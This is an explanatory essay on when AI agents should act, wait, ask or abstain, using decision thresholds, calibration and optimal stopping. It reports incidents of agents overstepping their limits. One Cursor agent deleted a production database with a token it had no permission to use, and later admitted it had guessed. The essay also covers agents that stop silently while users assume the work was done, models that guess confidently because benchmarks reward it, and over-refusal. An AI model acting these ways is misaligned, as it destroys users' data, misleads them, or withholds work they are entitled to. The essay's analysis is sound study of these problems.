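# When an AI agent should hold back: acting, waiting or abstaining when the target is uncertain

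## The choice between acting and holding back

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can run a command, send a payment or delete a file as well as produce text. Many of these tools are harmless to try. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of whether agents stop when they should, sorts the 541 tools in its test environments into lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which check a condition; and commit tools, which change something. Only 176 are commit tools. A commit action changes something outside the agent, and its target is the person, record, file or system it affects. The agent has a problem whenever it must decide while the right target is uncertain.

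An agent that misunderstands an instruction may have emptied a database table before anyone reads its report, whereas a reader can notice a chatbot's bad answer and discard it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, add that uncertainty accumulates over a long task. An unchecked assumption at step two becomes the basis for the steps that follow, and the agent usually leaves no record of when it made the assumption.

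### Two databases that fit

Suppose an agent looks after a small company's servers, and an engineer tells it to delete "the old staging database". Staging is a copy of a system where engineers test changes before they reach production, the live version that customers use. The agent finds two databases that fit. One dates from 2023, but a nightly test job may still write to it. The other dates from 2025, but nobody seems to have used it for four months. "Old" could mean the one that was created first or the one that is no longer used. The engineer has one of them in mind but has gone to lunch, so the agent may have to wait for an answer if it asks.

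A case is ambiguous when the evidence leaves real doubt about whether acting on a given target is right. Such cases are very ordinary. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 families of server and software maintenance tasks around real incidents and known tool behaviour, and used phrases such as "the old one" and "the stale config" to make the target harder to identify. When the agents acted on the vaguest of these references, they did the right thing and nothing more in only 8.6% of runs.

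Something close to the example happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane. A Cursor coding agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took about nine seconds. When Crane confronted the agent, it replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what went on inside it, but Railway confirmed the deletion and later restored the data.

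### What the agent can do

The agent with two databases in front of it has more choices than deleting one or giving up.

| Option | In the example | What becomes of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Delete the database that looks likelier | It closes, rightly or wrongly |
| Wait | See whether the test job writes to the 2023 database tonight | It stays open while evidence comes in |
| Pass | Leave this pair alone and free the space through a clearer case | The agent lets it go for a later one |
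| Ask | Send the engineer both names and ask which one | It stays open until the answer comes, and the agent then acts |
| Hand over, or defer | Leave the decision to the database administrator | It stays open in someone else's hands |
| Abstain | Report that the target is unclear and delete nothing | It closes without action |

Every option except acting is a way to hold, meaning not to act now. The holds can look identical from the outside, since each leaves both databases in place that afternoon. Researchers sometimes group them together too. Liu and colleagues use "abstention" for refusing, asking and otherwise withholding a critical action. This suits a test of whether the agent stopped, but it doesn't distinguish between what happens to the job afterwards in each case.

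A silent stop is worse than any of these holds. Ji and colleagues describe runs in which the agent neither finished the task nor asked about it, and sometimes produced only a plan or a rehearsal of the commands. An agent that stops this way may well leave the engineer assuming that the database is gone. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want an agent that pauses to say what is missing, and then to ask a question, run one limited check, or hand the task to a person.

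### Two kinds of delay

Waiting and passing both look like patience, but only an agent that waits expects to learn more about the same two databases. By tomorrow it will know whether the test job wrote to the 2023 database tonight, and an even guess may have become a fairly safe one. An agent that passes gives up this pair because another case may come along in which only one database fits.

Optimal stopping, the theory of when to stop observing and commit to a choice, covers both waiting for more evidence about one option and passing on that option in the hope of a better one, but the two decisions require different information. A doctor deciding whether to wait for a second scan of the same patient needs to know how likely the scan is to change the diagnosis and what the delay does to the patient. A homeowner deciding whether to pass on a low offer needs to know how good later offers tend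 to be, how many are still to come, and whether the first buyer will still be around.

Passing on a case makes sense only if a later one can take its place. If the agent's job is to free 500 gigabytes by Friday, it can skip the two databases it is unsure about and delete a clearly disused one instead. But if the engineer needs a particular database gone, passing leaves the job undone. Waiting makes sense only if more evidence is coming. The agent could watch the logs for a month and still learn very little about what the engineer meant by a word. An agent that confuses passing with waiting may wait on a case that more time won't resolve, or pass on one that a ten-second lookup would have settled.

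### What the doubt is about

Whether a lookup, a question or an approval will help depends on what the agent is unsure of. It may lack facts, such as whether the test job still writes to the 2023 database or which database an address leads to. The system holds these answers, and a read-only tool can often fetch them. On the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, a developer's report from July 2026 describes a coding agent that reset a live database while repairing the structure of a personal project's data. It was fairly clear that the developer wanted a repair, but the agent ran its commands against the wrong kind of database. It could have checked which kind it was.

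Doubt about what the user meant is different, because only the user has the missing information. The agent can't check a log to find out which sense of "old" an engineer had in mind. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" in a company with more than one Sarah. The agent doesn't know which Sarah, how much or why, and if it fills in any of these details, it is making a decision for the user. Ji and colleagues usefully distinguish vagueness about the operation from vagueness about its object. An agent told to "sort out staging" doesn't know what to do, while one told to "delete the old one" knows the operation but not which item to delete. The second kind of vagueness is well suited to a question, since the agent can list the candidates and ask the user to pick.

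An agent also needs the authority to act. It can know exactly which database the engineer wants deleted and still not be allowed to delete it, perhaps because the database belongs to another team or because company rules require a manager's approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that a written policy tied to specific tools should determine which steps need approval. They don't think the model should judge this from the wording of a request, because it can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can manipulate it into treating a risky step as routine.

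The PocketOS agent lacked permission as well as good evidence about the volume, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations at Railway, writes that the agent found a long-lived token, a credential stored on disk that Railway's systems accepted like any other. The token let the agent delete the volume but didn't give it permission to do so. An agent without permission needs to hold back even when it is certain of its target.

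In the running example, the engineer has the right to order the deletion, and the order covers one database. The remaining doubt is about facts and meaning, and for that kind of doubt it makes sense to consider the probability of being right.

### The two errors and their prices

The agent can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful act is acting when it should have held back, such as deleting a database that the engineer wanted to keep. A wrongful hold is failing to act when it should have, as when the agent leaves the likelier candidate alone and that was the one the engineer meant. Ji and colleagues distinguish two forms of overstepping, both of which can be wrongful acts. The agent may act on the wrong target, or it may go beyond the scope of the request, for instance by deleting the right database along with backups that nobody mentioned.

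To compare the errors, the agent needs a value for each outcome. In the example, deleting the right database is worth +1, deleting the wrong one is worth −19, and leaving both alone is worth 0. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic enough, since the right deletion saves a modest monthly bill while the wrong one can destroy a team's test data and set it back by days. At PocketOS, the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

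Suppose the agent thinks the two databases are equally likely to be the right target. Deleting either one has an average payoff of 0.5 × (+1) + 0.5 × (−19) = −9, so holding is better. The agent might still guess right and get +1. That would not count as a wrongful act, but it would be a bad decision, and an agent that regularly decides this way will do a lot of damage. Good decisions can also turn out badly. If the agent deletes only when it is 99% likely to be right, it will still destroy the wrong database about once in every hundred deletions.

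Even though a wrong action scores −19, the agent should still act when its doubt is small enough. Suppose its best candidate is right on 99 of 100 requests. Acting on all of them gains 99 points and loses 19, for a total of +80, while holding on all of them scores 0. If the best candidate is right on only 90 of them, acting every time gains 90 points and loses 190, for a total of −100, so holding is better. With these payoffs, the threshold is a 95% probability of being right, above which the agent should act.

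So holding back is a decision with drawbacks, even though it destroys nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian write that an agent that reaches a perfect safety score by refusing everything "is not safe; it is broken." The 0 in the example is also a simplification, because leaving both databases alone isn't harmless. An idle database full of customer records is a liability for as long as it exists, and asking the engineer a question interrupts their lunch. Where drawbacks like these matter, the option that causes them should get a negative number.

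### Confidence and calibration

This arithmetic depends on the agent's probability estimate, which may also be wrong. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated agent says "90%" on a thousand different cases, it is right on about 900 of them. If an agent says "90%" and deletes the wrong database, it may have been overconfident or only unlucky, and you would need a record of many similar cases to tell which.

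Overconfidence can lead an agent to act when it should hold back. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. It calculates that each deletion gains 0.8 points on average, so it goes ahead, but each deletion actually loses 1 point on average. An underconfident agent hesitates over deletions that it should carry out.

But calibration alone doesn't make an agent useful. An agent that answers "50%" for every pair of databases, and would be right half the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a clear case from an unclear one. A useful agent also needs confidence that varies with the difficulty of the case. *Ask or Assume* (2026) reports something similar in a system of cooperating coding agents, which asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The paper calls this well-calibrated uncertainty, which is a looser use of the term, since a system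 can ask at sensible moments without its percentages being accurate.

The probabilities of the two candidates need not add up to 100%, because the engineer may have meant a third database that the agent's search missed, or one that a colleague deleted last week. Ruling out one candidate therefore doesn't prove that the other is right.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The wrong deletion is so much worse than a wrongful hold largely because nobody can undo it. If the agent holds at noon, it can still delete the database at two o'clock, when it knows more. The option value of holding is what the agent gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

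The order of steps can matter for the same reason. Liu and colleagues describe a software travel agent that is told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several of the models they tested cancelled first, then found a problem with the rebooking and reported it to the user, who by then had no flight. Checking before cancelling would have taken almost no effort. But waiting can also remove an option. If seats on the next departure are selling fast, an agent that spends an hour making sure may lose the chance to book one.

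Agents do not reliably take any of this into account. When Ji and colleagues moved the same operation from a contained system to a shared or production one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it, the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the system around it. According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS agent deleted a volume through Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately, while customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the programming interface.

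A change like that alters the payoffs. Suppose an undo window cuts the loss from deleting the wrong staging database from 19 to 2, and the agent is 80% sure of its candidate. Without the window, deleting has an average payoff of −3. With it, the average is +0.4, and the agent should go ahead. The loss is smaller only if someone notices the mistake within the two days, and the agent may count on that only if it knows the window exists. PocketOS got its data back from offsite disaster backups that Railway also kept, but the cascading deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and for a while Crane believed that three months of reservations were gone.

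## Setting the threshold for a single case

The 95% threshold for deleting a database came from one set of payoffs, and other payoffs give other thresholds. The calculation is short if the agent must decide now, with no more evidence coming and no later case to turn to.

Let G be the gain from acting when that is right, L the loss from acting when it is wrong (written as a positive number), and h the payoff from holding. If the agent is right with probability p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and holding is worth h. Acting is better when

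pG − (1 − p)L > h.

Collecting the terms with p gives p(G + L) > L + h, so the agent should act when

p > (L + h) / (G + L).

In the database example, G is 1 and L is 19. If holding does no harm, h is 0 and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Now suppose an auditor arrives tomorrow and the old database contains customer records that the company should have erased. If leaving both databases in place therefore lowers h to −5, the threshold falls to 14/20, or 0.70. An agent that is 80% sure should hold in the first situation and delete in the second, because deleting averages −3 in both, which is worse than 0 but better than −5.

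L has to cover every consequence of a wrong deletion, including that the auditor can still find the database that should have been deleted. If the figure of 19 leaves this out, L should be 24, and the threshold is 19/25, or 0.76.

### Chow's rule

Most research on abstention uses a simpler version called Chow's rule. It is named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining scores 0. Putting G = 1, L = λ and h = 0 into the formula gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the system should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

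Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that any three payoffs of this kind reduce to a single number, the threshold. Adding the same amount to all three, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option is best. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this to simplify the rule. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining scores 0, so the average score from answering is p − τ and the threshold is τ.

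Chow's rule therefore still works when holding loses points, provided that payoffs are measured relative to holding. With the auditor on the way, the right deletion is 6 points better than holding and the wrong one is 14 points worse, so λ is 14/6 and the threshold is again 0.70. Using the raw loss of 19 would be a mistake because it ignores the points lost by holding.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 language models on questions with different penalties for errors, and its rule also includes a penalty for refusing. It deducts 2 points when a model refuses a question that it had enough information to answer, because the user then has to take the question to customer support or another system. If an error on such a question loses 19 points, the model should answer when it is at least 85% confident, whereas without the refusal penalty it would need 95%. If an error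 loses only 2 points, the model should give its best guess, however unsure it is.

### When the numbers are wrong

The agent will never know p, G, L and h exactly. How much this matters depends on how far p is from the threshold. The wrong choice between acting and holding is worse than the right one by (G + L) times that distance. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to measure how much a model loses through bad decisions.

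An agent loses little by acting just below the threshold, but much more if it is seriously overconfident. If the threshold is 0.95 and the agent deletes when its probability of being right is 0.93, it gives up 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 points, on average. If it believes the probability is 0.97 when it is really 0.80, it gives up 20 × 0.15, or 3 points, on average.

Misjudging L by a factor of two does fairly little harm. Doubling the loss from 19 to 38 raises the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.97, and halving it lowers the threshold to about 0.90. Either mistake loses less than one point per decision, even in the worst case. Ignoring the penalty for holding does more harm. An agent that is 90% sure and doesn't know about the auditor leaves both databases alone and scores −5, when deleting would have averaged −1. So a rough figure for L is often good enough, and the time saved is better used to find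 out what happens if nobody acts.

People may also disagree about the payoffs. If the engineer puts the loss from a wrong deletion at 9 and the database administrator puts it at 49, their thresholds are 0.90 and 0.98. With either threshold, the agent should hold if it is 60% sure and act if it is 99% sure. The disagreement matters only when the agent's confidence falls between the two thresholds, and then someone with authority over the database has to choose. It may be easier to skip the payoffs and ask that person how sure the agent should be before it deletes anything, since the agent uses the payoffs only to set that number.

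No single threshold suits everyone who uses a public ranking of models, so Ravikumar recommends publishing the scores at a range of thresholds. The choice of threshold can change the ranking a lot. Ravikumar re-scored the published results of eight older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o came second on plain accuracy but sixth after deducting one point for each error. With a two-point deduction, Claude 3 Sonnet came first, although it got only 5.7% of the questions right and didn't attempt 75%. A system that never answered would have scored higher than all eight models under either deduction.

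Comparing errors is another way to estimate the payoffs, since people judge consequences more reliably against a common reference than in isolation. Lei and colleagues had language models look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where a failure would matter most and least. A statistical model then turned these picks into a score for how serious a failure would be on each of 15,000 questions. People can check the resulting order, and the researchers compared a sample with human judgements. But someone still has to decide how many points separate the top of the scale from the bottom.

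### Is doing nothing the safe default?

The advice "when in doubt, do nothing" assumes that L is large and h is close to zero, which is fair for many commit actions. Holding usually keeps the option of acting later. An agent also rarely knows everything that depends on its target, as with the backups at PocketOS, and such side effects mostly make the true loss larger than the agent's estimate. The system has at least been running in its present state for a while, so leaving it alone is less likely to cause a surprise.

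But inaction can also be irreversible. Suppose an agent sees signs that ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for them, is spreading from a server. Disconnecting a healthy server loses 4 points in service. Leaving an infected one connected loses 100, because the files on other machines will be gone by morning. The payoff for holding therefore depends on whether the server is infected. If the probability of infection is p, the average payoff is −4(1 − p) for disconnecting the server and −100p for leaving it connected. Disconnecting is better whenever p is above 4/104, or about 4%, so it would be dangerous for the agent to wait until it was 95% sure.

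Holding can also have unknown side effects, as with the auditor whom nobody mentioned to the agent. It is still a sensible default for deletions and payments when nothing expires soon and no harm is already under way. But the agent has to check both conditions, which means looking at the risks of holding as well as the risks of acting.

Most tests of abstention give abstaining a score of exactly zero, which treats it as the safe default. The tests that developers watch most closely are instead biased against abstaining.

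### Grading that rewards a guess

A benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the formula, G is 1 and L and h are 0, so the threshold is 0 and a model with any chance of being right should guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. The paper argues that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and models, so they select for guessing.

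"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit but may score it below an answer that contains factual errors. SWE-bench, one of the nine, asks for fixes to real software and checks whether they pass a set of tests. An agent that breaks the software gets zero, and so does an agent that reports that the request is unclear.

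*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; the later version, in *Nature*) compares two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

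Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The 2025 wording instructs the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is Chow's rule solved for the penalty. (The preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) They would rather change the popular benchmarks than add more tests for hallucination, which developers can ignore. They accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application and the user, but think even an arbitrary penalty is fair if it is stated in advance.

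To show how the incentive changes, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

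The argument is convincing about incentives, but less convincing about how much they matter. Ravikumar, who wants similar reforms, concedes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved their models' abstention through later training without any change to the benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a threshold in real requests. A model could learn to be careful only when the prompt states a penalty.

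At least one prominent test does penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, deducts a point for each wrong answer, so its threshold is 50%. Ravikumar notes that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. The other 33 would have done at least as well by declining every question.

### Telling a model the stakes

Stating a penalty helps only if models act on it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this with six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered four-option questions from medical licensing exams, a general knowledge test and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompt stated the points for right and wrong answers, gave 0 for refusing, and told the model to score as high as it could. Two of the four scoring schemes penalized errors heavily.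 In the other two, even a random guess, right a quarter of the time, gained points on average, so a model had no reason to refuse.

The table gives the average scores on GPQA. A perfect run scores 1 and refusing everything scores 0.

| Points if right / wrong | Threshold | Stakes not stated | Stakes stated | Decision split into three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 0.89 | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
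| +1 / −4 | 0.80 | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| +4 / −1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| +8 / −1 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Telling the models the stakes barely helped when errors carried a large penalty. It slightly hurt when the penalty was small, because the models refused questions they should have guessed at. Even when a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions.

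However, the models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the science question with a pure gamble at the same odds, refusals in the extreme setting rose to between 93% and 99%. The models seem to struggle to combine three tasks: answering the question, judging how likely the answer is to be right, and weighing the payoffs. Giving each task its own prompt produced the gains in the last column of the table, while listing the same steps in a single prompt did not reliably help. Even with separate prompts, the average GPQA score in the costly settings was worse than the score for refusing every question.

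Newer and stronger models still have this problem. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang and colleagues found much the same in ten models, and telling a model to use its own confidence in deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. More reasoning can also make a model less likely to abstain when it should. In Lei and colleagues' test, which didn't state any penalties, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 61% of the answerable questions correctly without extended reasoning and 77% with a lot of it, but the share of unanswerable questions it refused fell from 79% to 63%.

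Other experiments suggest that models use their confidence but apply a threshold of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of the open model Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. They also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that experiment when the level was only 10%. A blind guess on these four-option questions is right 25% of the time. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored better by never answering.

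A model that abstains often may also be responding to the wording of the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that asked for either an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a high abstention rate in a larger model could also be a response to the wording.

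Agents similarly respond more to one half of the rule than to the other. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), agents could inspect safety evidence before going ahead with a task. They inspected more often when the prompt described the possible harm as more severe (a higher L), but responded far less to how probable it was (p).

Developers have found the same payoffs more effective as a training reward, although in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) a very high penalty produced a model that almost never answered. Without retraining, they can ask the model for its confidence and have ordinary software apply the threshold. When Wang and colleagues did this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, all ten models scored better at high penalties. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0. Yet none of the ten scored above 0, the score for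 always abstaining, because the confidence they reported was too high.

Moon used questions with known answers to correct the models' confidence before applying the threshold. The models then answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as they should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. But when Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, the models did worse at the 75% threshold than if they had never answered.

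## Waiting for more evidence on the same case

An agent can use a threshold to decide on the evidence it already has, but it can often get more. It could read the ticket behind the request, search the deployment scripts for a database name, or wait to see which database the test job writes to tonight. Each check takes time or money, so the agent has to weigh that against what it might gain.

### Act, abstain or check again

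Suppose the engineer meant one of the two databases, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. Each check points to the right database 80% of the time, and the checks' errors are independent. As before, deleting the right database is worth +1, deleting the wrong one is worth −19, and holding back is worth 0.

A check that favours the 2023 database multiplies the odds on it by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a check against it divides them by 4. After two checks in its favour the odds are 16 to 1, so p is 16/17, or about 94%. Deleting the database is then worth 16/17 − 19 × 1/17, or about −0.18, which is slightly worse than holding.

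Suppose the agent can make one more check, which has a 13/17 chance of also favouring the 2023 database. If it does, the odds rise to 64 to 1 and deletion is worth 9/13, or about 0.69. If the check goes the other way, p falls to 80% and the agent holds, which is worth 0. The check is therefore worth 13/17 × 9/13 = 9/17, or about 0.53, before subtracting any loss from making it. If that loss is less than 9/17, the agent should wait for the result.

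The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts this comparison in general form. If V(p) is the value of the agent's best plan when its better candidate is right with probability p, then

V(p) = max{ pG − (1 − p)L, h, −c + E[V(p′)] }.

The three terms are the payoffs from acting, abstaining and checking again. c is the loss from making a check, p′ is the probability after it, and E is the average over its possible results. V appears on both sides because the value of a check depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the number of checks is limited, the agent can work backwards from the point after the last check, when it can only act or abstain.

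The agent's confidence in a particular database may rise or fall after a check, but the expected change is zero. A check is worth running only if some result, perhaps combined with later checks, would change what the agent does. The table shows how much one final check is worth at different stages. "Checks ahead" means the number of checks for the better candidate minus the number against it, and the last column doesn't subtract the time or resources the check uses.

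| Checks ahead | Probability of being right | Delete now | Check once more, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −9 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An agent that considers only the next check can stop too early. Suppose each check deducts 0.1 points and there is no limit on their number. At even odds, no single result could justify a deletion, so this agent abstains. If one database already led the other by three checks, the agent would delete it immediately, because one more check would add only 0.04 points, less than the 0.1 it deducts. The best plan is to keep checking until one database leads by four checks, which gains 0.26 points on average from even odds. The agent then deletes at 99.6% confidence, above the 95% threshold that applies when it can't wait. But if each check deducts more than 1/7 of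 a point (about 0.14), an agent at even odds should abstain without checking.

### Four medical datasets

Doctors make the same comparison when they decide whether to order another test. In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) divided the information in four sets of patient records into three stages and calculated the average loss from deciding at each stage. Treating a healthy patient added 1 point to the loss, and missing a sick one added 5, or 10 in intensive care. Later stages also added points for delay and the burden on the patient.

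| Condition | Patients | Decide after stage 1 | Decide after stage 2 | Decide after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.154 | 0.152 | **0.116** |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.486 | **0.444** | 0.476 |
| Diabetes | 768 | **0.446** | 0.447 | 0.478 |
| Death in intensive care | 2,359 | 0.918 | 0.921 | **0.846** |

For breast cancer, waiting for the full set of cell measurements was worthwhile. For heart disease, the best time to decide was after the exercise test. Imaging and invasive tests made the predictions more accurate, but they reduced the loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008 and added a charge of 0.04. Glucose, weight and age were enough for diabetes. Adding pregnancies and family history changed the recommended action for only about 5% of patients.

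The intensive care figures show the danger of looking only one step ahead. Laboratory results cost slightly more than they saved, so a doctor who considered only the next stage would have stopped at vital signs and missed the large saving at the third stage. That stage added age, sex, type of unit, height and weight. Hospitals usually record these details at admission, but Foo and Chang put them last because of how much they added to the prediction.

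The charges for testing are also illustrative, and different charges could change the best stopping point, especially for diabetes, where the result is close. Each rule in the table stops every patient at the same stage. A doctor using the Bellman equation could instead stop early for a clear case and continue testing in a doubtful one, which would probably do better than any rule in the table.

### Wald's test

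An agent may have no reliable price for a check but still know how often it can afford to be wrong. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the standard method for this, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses. Here, H₁ is that the engineer meant the 2023 database, and H₀ is that they meant the 2025 one. After each check, the agent updates the likelihood ratio:

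Λ = (probability of the results so far if H₁ is true) / (probability of the results so far if H₀ is true).

The test has an upper boundary A and a lower boundary B. The agent accepts H₁ when Λ reaches A, accepts H₀ when Λ falls to B, and keeps checking while Λ is between them. If α is the acceptable chance of choosing H₁ when H₀ is true, and β the acceptable chance of the reverse, the boundaries are approximately

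A ≈ (1 − β)/α and B ≈ β/(1 − α).

The investigator chooses both risks in advance, as Wald explained in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945). If the company accepts a 5% risk of each error, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Each check multiplies or divides Λ by 4, so Λ first passes 19 when the 2023 database is three checks ahead and Λ is 64. The true error rate is then 1 in 65, or about 1.5%, which is lower than 5% because Λ jumps from 16 to 64. The formulas are exact only if evidence arrives so gradually that Λ lands on the boundary.

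The test stops early when the evidence is clear, so in this example it takes 4.8 checks on average. An agent that made a fixed number of checks and followed the majority would need 11 for an error rate at least as low. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

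Deducting points for errors and checks leads to the same kind of test. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick derived it in 1949 by working backwards from the payoffs, as Epstein and Ji (2019) recount in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*. The boundaries depend on how many points the agent loses for each error and each check. If each check loses it 0.1 points, for example, the agent should wait for a lead of four checks, although a lead of three already satisfies the 5% limit.

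Wald's test always ends in a choice between the two hypotheses, but an agent can also abstain. If an agent was right to start checking at even odds, and can run unlimited checks that each use the same resources, it should never abstain partway. Whenever the evidence balances out, the agent is back at even odds, and checking is as worthwhile as it was at the start. Abstaining partway makes sense when checks start to run out, require more resources each, or prove less reliable than expected.

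Language models can supply the checks too. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) describes a system that asks one language model after another a question with two possible answers, and stops when either answer has a probability of at least 1 − α, so the chance of a wrong decision is at most α. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide how many answers to sample.

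But repeated answers are often not independent. A model that misinterprets "old" once may misinterpret it the same way three times. If the three answers would always agree, they provide only as much evidence as one. The agent then assigns 98.5% probability to its answer when it should assign 80%, and it values a deletion at +0.69 when the correct value is −3. Checking an old ticket and a deployment script is better because they are less likely to share a mistake.

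### Delay before an irreversible step

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that waiting has extra value when a decision can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop natural land. Developers can still build next year if they wait, but they can't restore the land if people later learn that it was worth more untouched. Comparing the average benefits of building and not building ignores this difference, so it leads to too much building. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that invests now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so a project should earn enough to cover the value of that chance as well as its own cost.

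Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the engineer meant the 2023 database, and a log that arrives tomorrow will confirm whether that is right. Deleting the database today is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 19, or 0.40. If the agent waits, it can delete the database if the log confirms the choice and leave both databases alone otherwise, which is worth 0.97. Waiting is therefore worth 0.57 more than deleting today, even though the agent's confidence is already above the 95% threshold.

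If an undo window reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to 2, deleting today is worth 0.91, and waiting adds only 0.06. So if a day's delay subtracts 0.1, the agent should wait when the deletion is permanent and delete today when someone can reverse it.

Waiting can help even when an agent is choosing between gains. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) modelled a decision-maker, such as a robot, that must move to one of two rewards. It knows the size of one and can only estimate the other from noisy observations. Delay was most often the best choice when the rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting carried little penalty.

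They also calculated the most that another observation can add to the expected reward. If σ is the typical error of one observation, the second can add at most 0.28σ and the tenth at most 0.04σ. If each observation also reduces the reward by a fixed amount, that reduction eventually exceeds the most another observation can add, so making one is no longer worthwhile.

### When waiting stops paying

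Waiting has no option value if no useful evidence is coming. Server logs, for example, can't show what the engineer meant by "old". An agent should notice when its searches are finding nothing useful, and either look somewhere else or stop.

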